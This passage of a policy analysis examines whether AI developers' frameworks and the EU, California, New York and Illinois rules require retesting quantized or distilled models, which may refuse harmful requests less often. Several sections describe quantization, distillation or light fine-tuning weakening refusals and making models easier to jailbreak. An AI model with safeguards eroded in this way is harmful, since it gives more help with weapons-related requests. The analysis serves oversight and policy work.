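Anthropic's policy has no separate rule for quantized versions. If a 4-bit version counts as the same model, Anthropic has to report the model's evaluations but doesn't have to rerun them at 4 bits. The policy's closest equivalent to a rule about the served version covers safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep following that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly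 increase risk. If Anthropic had described a model's refusals as a safeguard and then found that quantization had weakened them, it would have to take this into account.

Readers of a Risk Report might still not learn the model's numerical precision. Anthropic may redact technical details to protect its intellectual property, although it must disclose that each redaction exists. An outside reviewer would see the redacted details in some cases, but Anthropic guarantees an external review only when its models can automate AI research to a very high degree and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the risk.

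A developer using a capability-based rule, like the one Google DeepMind applied to its Flash models, can detect that a smaller model has become more capable, but not that it has become more likely to misuse its capabilities.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most experiments on quantization used much smaller models. Training Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about one-fourteenth of the threshold.

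Providers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means.

A signatory carries out a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". It repeats the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, but it can reuse any parts of the earlier one that are "still appropriate". Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points, which can depend on, for example, time, stage of development or the amount of computation used to run the model. The signatory chooses these points and must justify them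 in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The 4-bit version in the example is therefore not a new model and doesn't need its own pre-market assessment. The developer must keep assessing the model throughout its lifecycle, but the code doesn't list a change of precision as a reason to test it again.

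Two of the code's opening principles support testing the served version. Assessments should take into account "the computing resources available at inference time", because these can affect how well safeguards work. Signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore argue that a developer should check whether quantization weakened the refusals it relies on. But the principle about computing resources is probably more about giving a model extra time to reason than about storing its weights in fewer bits, and neither principle requires testing at a particular precision.

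Under the code, the developer also has to give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions on the market and any differences in their risks and safeguards. That comes close to requiring disclosure of a 4-bit version that refuses less often. However, the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and a developer that has never compared the two versions may have no difference to report.

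### Models judged "similarly safe or safer"

The code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, called the safe reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the full process, with its risks judged acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which is presumed when both models are the developer's own.

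To qualify, the new model must not create materially different ways of causing systemic harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known differences from the reference model, including in its tendencies or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk.

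The distilled model in the example would pass the benchmark condition because it scores lower on every capability test. Its behaviour is harder to judge. The developer would know of a difference to take into account only if it had measured refusals and found that the distilled model was much easier to jailbreak than the original. A regulator could reply that a loss of refusals after distillation is foreseeable, since several experiments have found one, and that the developer therefore needs some evidence about behaviour before it can claim the exemption.

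Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, explains the exemption in *The EU Code of Practice* with the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus. The safeguards condition matters because a less capable model can have weaker safeguards. GPT-6 Luna, for example, was less capable than Astra but resisted fewer jailbreaks in biology.

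A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation. Its developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public may therefore see less evidence about the distilled model than about the original, even though more people may use the cheaper one.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It doesn't have to update a report if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. This commitment is weaker than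 the code's, under which signatories "will" run such tests at the trigger points they have chosen.

### When does a host become responsible?

If a developer publishes its model's weights, an independent host can make its own 4-bit version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. If the host can't find out how much computation was used to train a systemic-risk model, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations.

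Ordinary quantization is nowhere near this threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a modification would have to exceed about 1.3 × 10²⁵. AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model, and a pass through a transformer takes about two operations per parameter per token. With 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each, that is

2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (128 × 2,048) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷

or about one sixty-millionth of the threshold. The methods do some further calculations, but not enough to make up the difference.

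Even quantization-aware training would usually stay below the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the same model on 10 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. The host would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

The guideline measures how much computation a company used to modify a model, not what the modification did to it. This avoids treating everyone who fine-tunes a model as its provider, but it is a poor guide to safety. *Q-resafe* found that a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful answers removed most of a model's refusals. A host could do the same by accident and stay far below the one-third threshold. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, so it could take other evidence into account.

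The original developer still has to consider what people might do with published weights. Signatories to the code recognise the importance of cooperating with "downstream modifiers" when they assess risk. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what its testers should try before it releases weights. If testers remove a model's refusals and still find no dangerous capability, the result should also hold for most 4-bit copies that hosts make, but the test wouldn't measure how often those copies refuse requests.

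### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

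The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The developer in the example can therefore set a criterion based on capability and conclude that its 4-bit version doesn't need a new report. If its criterion included changes in safeguards, a large fall in refusals of requests about weapons could count as a substantial modification.

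OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's framework under this law. For models subject to the EU's Act, its examples of reasons to update a report include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities and new uses that materially increase risk. Neither example describes a model that has only been made cheaper to run.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break this rule by presenting 16-bit results as evidence about its product if it knew that its 4-bit version gave much more help with biological weapons. Saying that the results came from the 16-bit version would make them less likely to mislead, but the law doesn't expressly require this.

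Whether the laws cover a distilled model depends on how the developer made it. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This is well below the thresholds in both California and the EU, though the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. But when a developer modifies an existing model, California's SB 53 also counts the original training. A student made by removing parts of the large model and training the rest could therefore count as a frontier model, even if that last step took little compute.

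A host that only quantizes a model hasn't trained one with 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 doesn't treat it as a frontier developer. The law therefore doesn't require the host to test its version or disclose the precision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, which has no such rule. A definition based on computing power alone would exclude many distilled models, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to a developer's duties in 2027.

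Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could compare the tested version with the served one, which outsiders can't do for a closed model. But if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and that framework doesn't require tests after quantization, the developer could pass without having tested the quantized version it serves.

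### Applying the rules to the example

The table summarises what the developer would have to do under each set of rules, assuming it adopts OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

| Rules | 4-bit version | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No new safeguards if the original was below High and there is no sign of a capability gain. At High, safeguards must be sufficient for the deployment | The same. An unexpected, significant gain brings it under the framework |
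| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No explicit duty to test at 4 bits | Included in the next Risk Report, possibly in a group with the original |
| EU code | Part of the same model. New assessment if the earlier case for safety no longer holds | Own assessment if it is a systemic-risk model, with less work if similarly safe or safer |
| California SB 53 | New report only if the developer considers the change substantial | Report if the training that counts exceeds 10²⁶ operations |

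None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public that it tested at 16 bits and serves at 4.

A developer that tests more can end up with more obligations than one that tests less, because its duties depend heavily on what it knows. Suppose it tests the 4-bit version and finds that refusals of requests about biological weapons have fallen from 98% to 90%, so that the model answers five times as many. It would then have to reconsider a High model's safeguards under OpenAI's framework and its case for accepting the risk under the EU code, and be careful about what it told the public in California. If it doesn't run the test, it may have no evidence that any of these duties apply.

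### Is retesting every version worth the cost?

Developers have a reasonable case against repeating every test. OpenAI says its new requirements already slow its releases. Anthropic groups similar models to avoid redundant analysis, and the EU code accepts the same principle. The case against repetition is strongest for trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive to repeat.

Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In its account of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes completing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay gave its staff time to get better performance out of the model, and Anthropic later extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. But the same review, from 2024, found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and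 choosing the best. A developer that reuses such a result for its distilled and quantized models also carries over the underestimate of what the full model can do.

Critics have asked for more definite commitments about the tests themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to find and judge them in system cards. The lack of detail matters for quantized and distilled versions because a promise to test "the model" is easy to keep if the developer can choose which version to test and how thoroughly.

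The argument about cost is much weaker for refusal tests, because software can rerun them cheaply. They also fit the EU code's lighter evaluations at trigger points, which can be fully automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. A developer could make any change of precision a trigger point, rerun its refusal and jailbreak tests on the served version, and run the expensive trials only if the results had changed. Signatories have to justify their trigger points to the AI Office, so the Office could ask a developer why it left out quantization.
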